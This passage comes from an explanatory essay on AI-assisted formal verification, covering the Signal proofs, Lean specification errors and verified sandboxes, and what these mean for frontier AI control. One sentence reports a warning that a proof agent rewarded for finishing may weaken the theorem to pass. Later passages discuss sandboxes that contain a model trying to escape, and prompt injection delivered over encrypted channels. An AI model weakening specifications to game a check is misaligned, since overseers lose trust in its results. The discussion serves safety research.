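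*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the verification project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This was a useful check because a specification that was too weak might have let the flawed versions pass.

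This proof also has limits. It covers a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's software, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes. Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says only "over three million". The proof depends on about 26,000 lines whose correctness Lean's kernel cannot check. These lines describe the processor and define what the agents had to prove.

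### Why specifications become the bottleneck

Those 26,000 lines are only 0.4% of the total, but people have to get them right. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 260 hours. If the lines contain a mistake, the kernel will still accept the proof, because it checks only that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example of how a specification can go wrong unnoticed. Researchers asked an AI tool to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

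Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Its answer was essentially the description in the original Raft paper, and it passed every check despite having little to do with etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

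Anthropic's method avoids part of this problem because the fuzz tests already existed and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. Theorem used a similar idea in its earlier project, which translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean. Its researchers defined once what counts as a correct translation, and software then generated the specification for each statement. AI agents translated 97% of the statements without help. People spent about 15 hours on six very hard ones, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the proofs alone would have taken a human expert two and a half years.

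Even this single definition was hard to get right. Under an obvious definition, any true statement would count as a translation of any other true statement, so "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct. Theorem had to require that the parts of the two statements also match. Translation is also an unusually favourable task because the original text determines what the result should mean, whereas someone has to decide what a new program should do.

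Testing can catch some mistakes that a proof misses. Anthropic also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Only a comparison with real Python could show whether that description was accurate. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The remaining programs, about 850, involved known edge cases.

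Companies also have to use the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expects AI to lower the cost of specifications and proofs, but suggests organisational inertia could persist for some time. A bank, for example, may not replace working software just because a verified version exists.

### What this offers frontier AI

None of these proofs is about a neural network, but they matter for frontier AI because an agent can act only through ordinary software, such as a sandbox or CaMeL's interpreter. If engineers prove that a sandbox never lets a program write outside one folder, the guarantee holds for every model that runs inside it, including one that tries to escape. The proof would still have to cover the real operating system and hardware, or rely on assumptions about them.

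Secure software can also work correctly and still deliver a harmful message. If someone sends an agent a prompt injection over Signal, the encryption protects it in transit and it arrives intact. Whether the agent obeys depends on the model, and what the agent can do next depends on the policy, which people again have to write.

Proofs that take little work to produce are unlikely to help as much with the network itself. The argument about the 256-byte space works because a programmer chose that size for a reason, and the proof follows that reason. Nobody designed the individual weights of a language model, and nobody knows a comparably short reason why most of its behaviour should always be safe. AI may eventually find such reasons, but someone would still have to define "safe" before it could prove anything.

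Researchers can now prove something at every level, from the weights to the physical world, but the proofs that cover the largest models do so by leaving out the model's reasoning. The table compares the four things people try to prove something about.

| Object of proof | What people can prove today | For what size | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Small changes to one input will not change the label | Image classifiers, and transformers of up to about six layers | That a frontier model is harmless or truthful |
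| Model output | Finished text follows a grammar, type rules or a list of permitted values | Models of any size | That the text is true, safe or useful |
| Surrounding software | No specified crash, certain properties of encryption, or no tool call that breaks a policy | Programs with tens of thousands of machine instructions, around a model of any size | That the specification is right, and that real hardware and other software match the assumptions |
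| Effects in the world | A measured quantity stays within a limit, as in the tank | Small systems that a few equations describe | That the equations cover everything that matters, and that no harm occurs outside them |
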